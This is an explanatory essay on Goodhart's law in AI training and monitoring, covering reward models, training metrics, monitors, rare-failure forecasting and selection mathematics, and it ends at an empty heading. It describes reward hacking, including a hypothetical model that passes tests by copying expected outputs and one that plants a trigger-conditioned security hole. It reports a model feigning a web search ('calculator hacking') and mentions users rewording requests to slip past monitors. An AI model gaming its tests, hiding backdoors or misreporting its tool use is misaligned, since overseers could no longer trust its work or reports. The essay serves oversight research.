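# Goodhart's law in the monitoring of AI systems: when single-number measures mislead

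## What is monitored, and what Goodhart's law says

Goodhart's law is that a statistical measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people use it as a target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made this observation about monetary policy in 1975. Machine-learning researchers now cite it often, because people who train and run AI systems judge them largely by single numbers: the reward a model earns in training, its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), the alarm level of an automatic monitor, and a few statistics about the training process.

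The *goal* is the property somebody cares about, such as whether a model's code does what the user wanted. Measuring the goal directly is usually impossible or expensive, so people use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The *discrepancy* is the difference between the proxy's value and the goal's value. A *monitored quantity* is any number people compute from a model or its outputs and watch to judge how the model is doing. Some monitored quantities are proxies for a goal, while others only help people check that training is running smoothly.

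### How a language model learns

A language model takes a stretch of text, cut into short units called tokens, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which in current systems number in the billions. In the first phase of training the model works through a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that really come next get higher probability. The quantity the algorithm pushes down is the loss:

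loss = average over positions of −log₂ p(actual next token)

A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 2 bits at that position, and at 0.5 the loss is 1 bit. After each batch of text, the training algorithm computes the gradient, which is the set of derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. It then moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

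The resulting model is good at continuing text, but not necessarily useful. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers, each answer receives a score, called the reward R(x, y), and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the model in this setting a *policy*, written π, which gives a probability distribution over outputs y for each input x. The goal is to maximise the average reward over inputs from a dataset and outputs from the policy.

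The reward comes from either a reward model or an automatic checker. Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. It learns to give each answer a number r such that the probability of a person preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores one point higher than B, there is a 73% chance that a person prefers A. For mathematics and programming, developers can often use an automatic checker instead, which gives 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer or the tests pass, and 0 otherwise. Both rewards are proxies, because a reward model learns only from the comparisons, and a test suite will pass some programs that do not do what they are meant to do.

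How the reward turns into parameter changes varies with the recipe. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, a system for training language models to act over several turns in small games and a simulated web shop, use two common ones, PPO and GRPO. GRPO is the easier to follow. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

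If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the first two attempts and lowers it for the others. When all four attempts score the same, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Both recipes also compute the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and cap the benefit once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, which discourages large policy changes in a single update.

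### The numbers in the log

The **gradient norm** is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a model with two parameters and derivatives 3 and 4, the norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. People log it because a sudden spike suggests that the next update will be unusually large and may damage what the model has learned. Many training programs also shrink any gradient whose norm exceeds a set limit.

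**Policy entropy** measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. At one position it is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible token. It is 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely and 0 when one token is certain. The log usually shows the average over many positions. Reinforcement learning works by comparing different attempts, so a policy that always produces the same attempt gives it nothing to compare. Falling entropy is the usual sign that a policy has stopped exploring.

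**KL divergence** (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. At one position it is Σ π log₂(π/π_ref), summed over the possible tokens. If the reference gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. Swapping the two distributions changes the result to about 0.74 bits. Developers log KL, and often subtract a multiple of it from the reward, because a policy that has moved far from the reference may have lost abilities that the reward does not cover.

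**Reward** appears in the log as an average over recent attempts and is the most direct sign of whether training is achieving its objective. Wang and colleagues also log its standard deviation, because a policy whose attempts all earn the same reward has probably started repeating itself.

A *monitor* is a classifier or second model that scores a model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activations for unwanted behaviour. This score is called the *readout*. Companies use monitors because nobody can read everything a deployed model writes. One of the simplest kinds computes a weighted sum of the network's activations h using learned weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1: score = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

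**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the monitor separates bad outputs from good ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Suppose two bad outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The monitor ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A monitor that assigned scores at random would get 0.5 on average. AUROC is useful because it lets people compare two monitors without first choosing an alarm threshold.

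AUROC is attractive because it doesn't depend on how common bad outputs are, but this also means that a monitor with an excellent AUROC can raise mostly false alarms. Such a monitor might, at some threshold, catch 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flag 1% of good ones. If one output in 10,000 is bad, then a million outputs contain 100 bad ones. The monitor catches 90 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

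### Where the law comes from

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and one of his tasks was to study whether the public's demand for money was predictable. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the estimates looked quite stable. The Bank adopted £M3, a broad measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, as its main gauge of monetary conditions, and used his results as one argument for abolishing direct controls on bank lending in 1971. Within a couple of years, the relationship he had estimated had broken down. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the reform itself, which led banks to compete for deposits by offering higher interest rates. This increased £M3, while the narrower measure M1 behaved as before. Similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the central bank's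 chosen indicator.

This led Goodhart to write what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. He had noticed this pattern across countries but had not formally tested it. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a later discussion paper from the same bank, describes a more systematic comparison by the economist Andersen, who found in 1985 that the targeted measure related to the economy differently from the untargeted ones in each country he studied.

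The version most people quote is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who adapted a line of Keith Hoskin's in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording omits Goodhart's "tend to", and so leaves out the possibility that a targeted measure sometimes stays good.

Two related ideas date from the same years. The American psychologist Donald Campbell's law holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to track. In one of his examples, a schooling experiment in Texarkana paid contractors by their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the test. The economist Robert Lucas's critique (1976) holds that a model fitted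 to data from one policy cannot reliably predict the effects of another, because people change how they make decisions when the policy changes. Goodhart, who stated his own law as a joke, points to Lucas for the serious argument behind it.

In all three cases the measure fails because people respond to it. When a language model is trained, a measure can fail without anyone responding to it, because gradient descent moves the model's parameters wherever the reward rises. Machine learning therefore needs a broader definition. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as any case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. It lists four causes (noise, extreme values, intervention and adversaries), only the last of which requires a second party with aims of its own. It also makes the fair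 criticism that people have stretched the law until its meaning is ambiguous.

### Omission and pressure

A good deal of that ambiguity comes from using one name for two failures.

The first is *omission*. A single number leaves out most of what a model does, so it can mislead even when nobody is optimizing for it. Consider two models with an average entropy of 0.5 bits. One is completely certain at half of all positions and splits its probability evenly between two tokens at the rest. The other puts 89% on one token and 11% on another at every position. The logged value is the same for both, although the first model has real decision points and the second has a little randomness everywhere. The false-alarm problem with AUROC is also omission, since AUROC doesn't account for how common bad outputs are.

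The second failure requires *optimisation pressure*, meaning any process that favours models with better values of the proxy. The number may have been a good guide at first, but the pressure moves the model into states where the number improves without matching progress towards the goal. The familiar example is reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward in a way that does not serve the goal the reward stands for. Experimenters have deliberately produced the same failure by training too long against a learned reward.

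When a number leaves out part of the goal, pressure can raise the number without improving that part, so omission often determines where pressure does damage. The two problems still need different remedies. More or better measurements help against omission, but they help much less against pressure if training or selection also uses them. Against pressure, the safer course is a *held-out check*, a direct test of behaviour that is not used in training or selection. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) likewise treats getting a metric closer to the true goal as one of two distinct but intertwined problems.

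Pressure on a number is harder to spot when people apply it by choosing between models or runs than when the number is part of what training maximises. Suppose a team saves a copy of the model (a checkpoint) every few hours and releases the one with the best benchmark score. The benchmark is not part of the loss, but the team has used it to choose which model the public gets. An engineer applies the same kind of pressure by trying twenty learning rates and keeping the one with the smoothest gradient norm, or by abandoning every run that spikes. Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model covers these cases. In it, a "regulator" admits only states whose proxy value exceeds some threshold, and this selection is enough for two of their four causes to operate, without any intervention in the system.

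*RAGEN* contains both kinds of pressure. Wang and colleagues add a small entropy bonus to the training objective, with a weight of 0.001, so the entropy in their runs is partly a result of training for it. The standard deviation of reward was not part of the objective. They first monitored it as a warning sign, then used it to control training by ranking tasks and keeping only those where the model's results varied most, by default the top quarter. This seems to have worked. On Frozen Lake, a game on a slippery grid, keeping the top 75% postponed the collapse of PPO training from about step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top half prevented it. However, if average variability were computed only over the tasks that were kept, it would jump as soon as the filter was turned on, even though the model had not changed. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by computing their evaluation metrics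 on 256 fixed prompts per environment.

To show that pressure is at work, researchers have to show that the number tracked the goal better before the pressure than after it, and few kinds of evidence can do this cleanly. A mathematical argument establishes what follows from its assumptions, but whether a given model meets them has to be tested. Logs of training runs come from real models and record what changed first. They seldom show why, because several numbers tend to change together when a run goes wrong and few teams can afford to repeat a large run with one thing changed. In a controlled experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time and increase the pressure while measuring the goal. However, the goal has to be something they can measure, which often means using a small model or an artificial task. An auditor who re-marks a benchmark can establish that a published score is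 wrong and by how much, though it is harder to separate the error caused by bad questions from the error caused by pressure on the score. Incident reports prove that a failure can happen in a system people use. They can't show how often it happens, since nobody files a report when the number was right, and they are frequently written by the company that built the system.

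## The mathematics of describing a model by one number

A *projection* maps many dimensions to few, so different inputs can share one value. Every monitored quantity is a projection, because it reduces all of a model's parameters to a single number. We can use calculus to estimate how many different models share a given value.

### Counting the free directions

Write f(θ) for the monitored quantity, where θ is the list of the model's d parameters, and suppose f is smooth, with no jumps or corners. If the parameters change by a small amount δ, then

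f(θ + δ) ≈ f(θ) + ∇f · δ

Here ∇f is the gradient of f, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. To a first approximation, the value stays the same whenever ∇f · δ = 0. If ∇f is not zero, this is one linear equation in d unknowns, so it rules out one direction of movement and leaves d − 1. The implicit function theorem gives the exact result that, near θ, the models with the same value of f form a smooth surface of d − 1 dimensions. For example, if there are three parameters and f is the distance from the origin, the models with f = 5 form a sphere, which is a two-dimensional surface.

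A second number adds a second equation that the parameters must satisfy. Fixing the first parameter at 3 reduces the sphere of radius 5 to a circle of radius 4. In general, k numbers leave d − k dimensions free in a model with d parameters, provided that no number's gradient is a linear combination of the others'. Logging entropy in both bits and nats therefore adds no constraint, because one is a constant multiple of the other. For a model with a billion parameters, four independent numbers leave 999,999,996 dimensions free, and a thousand would still leave 999,999,000.

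The argument fails where the gradient of f is zero, as it is for the loss at its minimum. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) avoids this problem by treating the error on each training example as a separate condition. With N examples and more parameters than examples, the models with zero loss, if any exist, typically form a surface of d − N dimensions. Language models usually train on more tokens than they have parameters, so the theorem doesn't cover their first phase of training, but the same counting applies to a benchmark. Fixing a billion-parameter model's probability of the right answer on each of 10,000 questions still leaves 999,990,000 free directions. Benchmark accuracy constrains the model even less, because it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, and a small enough change in any direction usually doesn't switch any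 answers.

One objection is that many of these directions don't affect behaviour. In a ReLU network, where each unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, one can double all the parameters feeding a unit and halve the weights leading out of it without changing any output. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) therefore counts only the independent ways in which small parameter changes alter the function that the network computes. Transformers, the design behind most language models, have similar redundancies. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes how one can transform some weights in an attention head (a component that draws information from other tokens) and undo the effect in others. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) gives a formula for the number of redundant dimensions:

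2 × layers × heads × (head size)² + ½(width − 1)(width − 2)

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, a head size of 64 and a width of 768. The formula gives about 1.5 million redundant dimensions out of 124 million, or 1.2%.

The true number of redundant directions may be higher. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) sampled 5,000 parameter settings for each of several tiny networks. With depth 4 and width 15, 66% of the settings had the largest possible functional dimension, but with depth 6 only 5% did. Training may also use fewer dimensions than the model has, and *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points to methods that restrict training to a small subspace. But even if 99% of a billion directions were redundant, the other ten million would still change what the model does, so a single number still couldn't describe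 it.

A more serious limitation is that the count shows only that different models are possible. It doesn't show how differently they behave or whether training would produce them. To find out, we have to look at particular statistics.

### What the averages leave out

The gradients (3, 4), (−3, −4) and (5, 0) all have norm 5. Suppose training moves against the gradient with a step size of 0.1, and the second parameter controls how often the model refuses dangerous requests. The steps are (−0.3, −0.4), (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.5, 0), so the second parameter falls, rises or stays the same, but the logged norm is 5 each time. The norm of an averaged gradient also doesn't show how much the examples in a batch differ. Two examples with gradients (103, 4) and (−97, 4) have the same average as two examples that both have (3, 4). People usually log the norm to track the size of the updates, and it does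 measure that, since all these steps have length 0.5.

Two models can have the same average entropy but spread it differently over the tokens, like the two models at 0.5 bits, and the spread affects how often a model repeats itself. For example, two models could each average 0.1 nats over 100 tokens (nats use natural logarithms, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The first has an entropy of 0.1 at every token, which corresponds to a 98% chance of one token and 2% of another. The second has an entropy of 1.0 at ten tokens, which corresponds to three options with probabilities of about 55%, 25% and 20%, and zero at the other 90. The first model produces its single most likely answer about one time in eight and the second about one time in 400, so the second gives reinforcement learning more varied attempts to compare.

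KL divergence has a similar problem when averaged across prompts. A policy that moves 20 nats from the reference model on only 0.1% of prompts, and doesn't change on the rest, adds just 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 nats to the average. On the affected prompts, its typical answer is about e²⁰, or 485 million, times as probable as it was under the reference model. The average would rise by the same 0.02 nats if the policy instead shifted one choice between two words from 50:50 to 60:40 on every prompt. About 60% of batches of 512 prompts would contain none of the affected prompts.

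A reward loses information even before it is averaged. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward as a compression that gives different behaviours the same score. Its example is a flawed scorer that rates a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally.

### Ten failures in 10,000 trials

Suppose a tester runs 2,000 prompts five times each and sees ten failures. The model might fail 0.1% of the time on every prompt, or it might fail every time on two prompts and never on the rest. The failure rate is 0.1% in both cases, but the practical problem is different. If the failures are concentrated, anyone who finds a bad prompt can reproduce the failure at will, and the developer has something specific to fix. If they are spread evenly, the developer has no specific prompt to fix, and a user who tries any prompt 1,000 times has a 63% chance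 of seeing at least one failure.

If n users each send one prompt, drawn independently from the same population, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p̄)ⁿ, where p̄ is the average failure probability. This chance depends only on p̄ and n, not on how the risk is distributed across prompts. But p̄ is hard to estimate from a small test. If one prompt in 100,000 always fails and the others never do, a test of 1,000 prompts will find no failures 99% of the time, while a million users would see about ten.

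More realistic testing partly solves this problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had a candidate model write the next response. They used the rate of each type of misbehaviour in these responses to forecast its rate after release. Across 60 forecasts covering three OpenAI models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is a good result for average rates, but for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error for that model was a factor of 21, with a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 against an actual rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues also note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

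### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures before seeing any. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model will almost certainly pass a single test on a prompt with p = 0.0001, but it is much more likely to fail on that prompt than on one with p = 10⁻¹².

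The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate p for every prompt in the evaluation set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(fraction of prompts scoring at least ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

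The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. For the Gumbel family, the logarithm in step 3 is close to linear far enough out in the tail. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family applies, by analogy with how training loss falls as compute grows.

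The line means that −log p for the riskiest prompts shrinks as a power of n. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% starts at p = 10⁻⁸ and the top 0.1% at p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the prompts are ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, p is 10⁻² for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. A tester who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably see no failures, but the forecast is that someone in a larger deployment will find a prompt that causes a failure one time in ten.

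Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when going from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the mean error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, which is a concern for anyone using the method to make a release decision.

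The tail method still did better than the baseline, which fitted a normal distribution to the scores of all the evaluation prompts using just their mean and standard deviation. This summary of the ordinary prompts predicted the extreme ones poorly, with a mean error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The baseline underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the tail method. The gap was wider for forecasts of the fraction of prompts above a given danger threshold, where mean errors were about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the tail method and 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline.

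These results have two important limits. The simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests, whereas real ones can involve billions of queries. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, but real attackers change their prompts when an attempt fails.

To save computing time, most of the experiments by Jones and colleagues also used a proxy, the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword. Their forecasts of whether the riskiest prompt would exceed a probability of 0.5 were correct in 75% of cases.

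Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. Sampling until one appears would be too slow, so they make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations and sample from that. They score each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one, score harmless answers zero, and average the scores. This technique, called importance sampling, corrects for sampling from the unsafe model. It can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it needs access to the model's weights and an automatic judge of harm.

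Angell and colleagues also show how misleading one answer per prompt can be. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers generated one answer per request by choosing the most likely token at each step. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. An ordinary rephrasing of one request raised Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A single prompt's risk therefore also omits too much, but the researchers found that the distribution of risk over many prompts predicted the worst risk on other prompts well. They drew both sets at random from rewordings of the same 309 requests, so the new prompts may have closely resembled the original ones.

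The probability that a model behaves in a certain way depends on both the model and the set of prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. To reach these rare cases, they use a series of increasingly severe thresholds and multiply the probabilities of passing each one. Their estimates varied substantially with the method of generating prompts, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use.

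### When one number is enough

A single number is enough if it measures exactly what we want to know. For example, the average loss on a large sample of text directly measures how well a model predicts that kind of text on average. If the loss is 2.0 bits per token, an ideal compression program using the model's probabilities could store the sample in about 2.0 bits per token.

Statistics has a precise version of this idea. A summary T of some data is a *sufficient statistic* for an unknown quantity q if the distribution of the data, given T, doesn't depend on q. Someone who has T can then learn nothing more about q from the rest of the data. For example, if every trial fails independently with the same probability q, any particular sequence of 10,000 trials with k failures has probability

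qᵏ(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Only k appears in the formula. Given ten failures, every arrangement of them is equally likely whatever q is, so the total is a sufficient statistic for q.

A tester can check the assumption that every trial has the same q by counting the failures on each prompt, but not from the total alone. In the test with 2,000 prompts and five runs each, if the risk were spread evenly, the ten failures would fall on ten different prompts about 98% of the time. If it were concentrated in two prompts, each would fail all five times. A record of which prompt each failure came from is enough to distinguish these cases without new trials.

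Jones and colleagues argue that the upper tail is sufficient to forecast deployment risk, using "sufficient" loosely to mean that one can calculate the risk from the tail. This holds for the riskiest prompt and for the fraction of prompts above a threshold. To calculate the chance of at least one failure, they also use the ordinary prompts from the evaluation set, because many small probabilities can add up to a large one.

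Extra numbers are useful when they distinguish cases that call for different decisions. A histogram of entropy per token distinguishes high uncertainty at ten tokens from slight uncertainty at every token. The angle between successive gradients distinguishes a steady direction from a reversal. Per-group averages help when performance differs by type of input. For example, if 90% of the text is prose and the rest is code, a model with a loss of 2.0 bits on both has the same overall loss as one with 1.9 on prose and 2.9 on code.

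A histogram of 1,000 prompts contains almost no information about behaviour that occurs on one prompt in 100,000, and group averages only help if somebody has thought of the right groups. For example, GPT-5.1 showed a new misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. A table of previously known misbehaviours would not have included it. Their automated audit of simulated conversations, run after the fact, found it because the audit checked the outputs for unfamiliar behaviour.

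### Four healthy curves and three models

Suppose a developer trains a coding model on 1,000 programming tasks, with a reward of 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 otherwise. Average reward climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.8. KL divergence rises slowly from 0 to 5 nats per answer, entropy falls gradually from 0.60 to 0.30 nats per token, and the gradient norm stays near 1.0. Most people would be happy with this run. The table gives three models that it could have produced, assuming for simplicity that all answers are the same length and that only two parameters have non-zero gradients.

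| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with sound code | 800 tasks | 600 tasks | 799 tasks |
| Other passes | none | 200 tasks, by copying the expected outputs into the code | 1 task, with a hidden security hole |
| **Average reward** | **0.8** | **0.8** | **0.8** |
| KL by task | 5.0 on all | 4.0 on 800, 9.0 on 200 | 4.985 on 999, 20 on 1 |
| **Average KL** | **5.0** | **5.0** | **5.0** |
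| Entropy by task | 0.30 on all | 0.35 on 800, 0.10 on 200 | 0.30 on 999, 0 on 1 |
| **Average entropy** | **0.30** | **0.30** | **0.30** |
| Gradient | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| **Gradient norm** | **1.0** | **1.0** | **1.0** |

The averages agree to the precision shown. They can also agree throughout training, because if the value for each group of tasks changes linearly from the same starting values, the average over the groups also changes linearly.

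A histogram of KL by task would have one peak for model A and two for model B, and the second peak should prompt someone to read the code. New tests that neither model has seen would confirm the difference between them, since A would still pass about 80% and B only about 60%. Those tests wouldn't distinguish A from C, whose code works, but the KL histogram would, because C's one unusual task appears as an isolated value at 20.

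Now suppose C writes the security hole only when a prompt mentions a particular company, and none of the 1,000 training tasks mentions it. C could have learned to do this in the first phase of training, before the reference copy existed. C can then have the same value as A on every training task, so no average or histogram over those tasks will distinguish the two. The developer would need to test the model on a prompt that names the company and check the resulting code for security holes.

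## The mathematics of selecting by a proxy

When a team keeps whichever answer, checkpoint or training run scores best, errors in the score affect which one it keeps. The harm depends on how the errors are distributed, especially how often very large ones occur.

### Four causes of failure

All four causes that Manheim and Garrabrant list can arise in monitoring a model. The *regressional* cause is that selecting for a high score also selects for measurement errors that raise the score. Suppose 20 checkpoints would each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, and a team tests each on 500 questions. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring checkpoint will average about 74% on the test and 70% on new questions. Only an exact measure avoids this effect.

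The *extremal* cause is that a relationship which held for ordinary cases fails at extreme values. A reward model trained on answers of 100 to 300 words may have learned that longer answers are better. Training another model to score well on it could produce 3,000-word answers in which the extra length is padding. Here the learned relationship was too simple from the start. In other cases the relationship itself changes beyond some value, for example if the reward model ignores everything after the first 2,000 words.

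The *causal* form of Goodhart's law occurs when someone changes the number without changing what it used to indicate. A spike in gradient norm can point to a bad batch of data. If a team shrinks gradients that exceed a limit and logs the norm afterward, the log will never show a spike above that limit, but the bad batches will still be in the data.

The *adversarial* cause involves a second party with aims of its own. A user who wants help with a cyberattack can reword a request until the monitor's score drops below the alarm threshold. Once users do this, a low score is weaker evidence that a request is harmless.

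The theorems that follow are about selection and optimisation by a single party, so they bear mainly on the regressional and extremal causes.

### The best of a thousand

Suppose every candidate has a proxy value M and a goal value G, both in standard deviations from their averages. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

G = ρM + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of M. A candidate with proxy value m has an expected goal value of ρm. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the winner scores about 3.24 on the proxy and 3.24ρ on the goal. With ρ = 0.9 the goal value is 2.92, and with ρ = 0.5 it is 1.62.

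Choosing among a million candidates raises the winner's proxy value to about 4.86 and, with ρ = 0.9, its goal value to about 4.38. More selection keeps helping, although the goal lags behind the proxy. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper that compares Goodhart's law with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, uses the approximation √(2 ln N) for the best of N candidates, which is too high for small N (3.72 for 1,000). It also shows that when the proxy is the goal plus independent noise, a fraction ρ² of the proxy's gain in raw units is real and the rest is noise. With ρ = 0.9, the split is 81% to 19%, however many candidates there are.

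### Why the tail of the error matters

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, drop the assumption that everything is normal. They write

M = G + ξ

where ξ is the discrepancy, which they mostly take to be independent of G. They call the ratio of the two standard deviations ε, so ε = 0.1 means that the errors vary a tenth as much as the goal. Then they keep only the top fraction α of candidates by M and calculate the correlation between M and G among those that remain, written ρ_α. If this correlation falls to about zero, further selection is useless, and they call this the *weak* Goodhart's law. If it becomes negative, further selection is harmful, and they call this the *strong* law.

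When G and ξ are both normal, the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly. The table gives the figures for ρ = 0.9, with candidates ranked by proxy value.

| Candidates kept | Correlation of M and G among them | Average goal value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.65 | 1.58 |
| Top 1% | 0.54 | 2.40 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.47 | 3.03 |

The proxy becomes worse at ranking the remaining candidates, but their average goal value keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that normally distributed errors cause little trouble until the selected fraction α is as small as exp(−1/(2ε²)). With ρ = 0.99, that is about one candidate in 50 billion.

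Errors with thicker tails behave differently. Comparing a good candidate (G = 1) with a poor one (G = 0) shows why. To reach a threshold m, the good one needs an error of at least m − 1 and the poor one needs at least m. The next table shows how many times more likely the good candidate is to pass.

| Distribution of the error | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7 | 110 | 15,000 |
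| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding x is x⁻⁴ | 16 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

With normal errors, the good candidate's advantage grows as the threshold rises. With exponential errors, the advantage stays the same, because the chance of an extra unit of error is the same however large the error already is. With power-law errors, the advantage shrinks towards zero, because a candidate that needs an error of 100 to pass is almost as likely to pass as one that needs 99.

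The strong law appears in the power-law case. Power-law errors of this kind that exceed x average 4x/3. At m = 10, the poor candidates that pass have an average score of 13.3, while the good ones average 9 × 4/3 + 1 = 13. Among the candidates that pass, the highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worse ones. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average first rises with the threshold, then falls back towards 0.5, the average without selection. Strict selection is "harmful" here because it does worse than moderate selection, though it does no worse than not selecting at all.

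If the goal also has a power-law tail, the result depends on whether the goal or the error has the thicker tail. When large goal values are more common than large errors, an extreme score usually comes from an excellent candidate, and the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers approaches 1.

### How selective can one safely be?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb, which is not to keep a smaller fraction than α ≈ ε. Since the error is independent of the goal, ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²), and so

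α ≈ ε = √(1/ρ² − 1)

For ρ = 0.9, they give a limit of about 49% (the formula gives 48%). For ρ = 0.99, the limit is 14%, and keeping only the top 1% safely requires ρ = 0.99995. These numbers are surprising because most people would call a correlation of 0.9 excellent.

The reasoning behind the rule starts with a goal value G spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors that are never negative. While the threshold is below 1, raising it removes candidates with poor goal values. Once it reaches 1, every candidate that passes does so only because its error raised its score. The fraction that passes at that point is the chance that the error exceeds the shortfall, 1 − G. Because the shortfall is also spread evenly between 0 and 1, this chance is about equal to the average error when errors are small. The average error is of the same order as the errors' standard deviation, which is proportional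 to ε.

This argument gives the order of magnitude but not the constant. A goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 1/√12, so for exponential errors the limit is about ε/√12, or 0.29ε. El-Mhamdi and Hoang print ε√12 in their theorem for this case, which doesn't match that standard deviation. The limits for the three correlations are then 14%, 4% and 0.3%. They are more lenient than the published percentages by a factor of about 3.5, but still strict for anyone who picks the best of 1,000.

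The rule applies only when the goal is bounded and the errors have exponential or thicker tails. It is far too strict for normal errors, and also too strict when the goal and error both follow power laws. In one power-law example with ε = 1/256, the strong effect appeared only when selecting about the top one in 4 million. A team that knows only the correlation between its proxy and its goal therefore can't tell how selective it can safely be.

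### When the error depends on the goal

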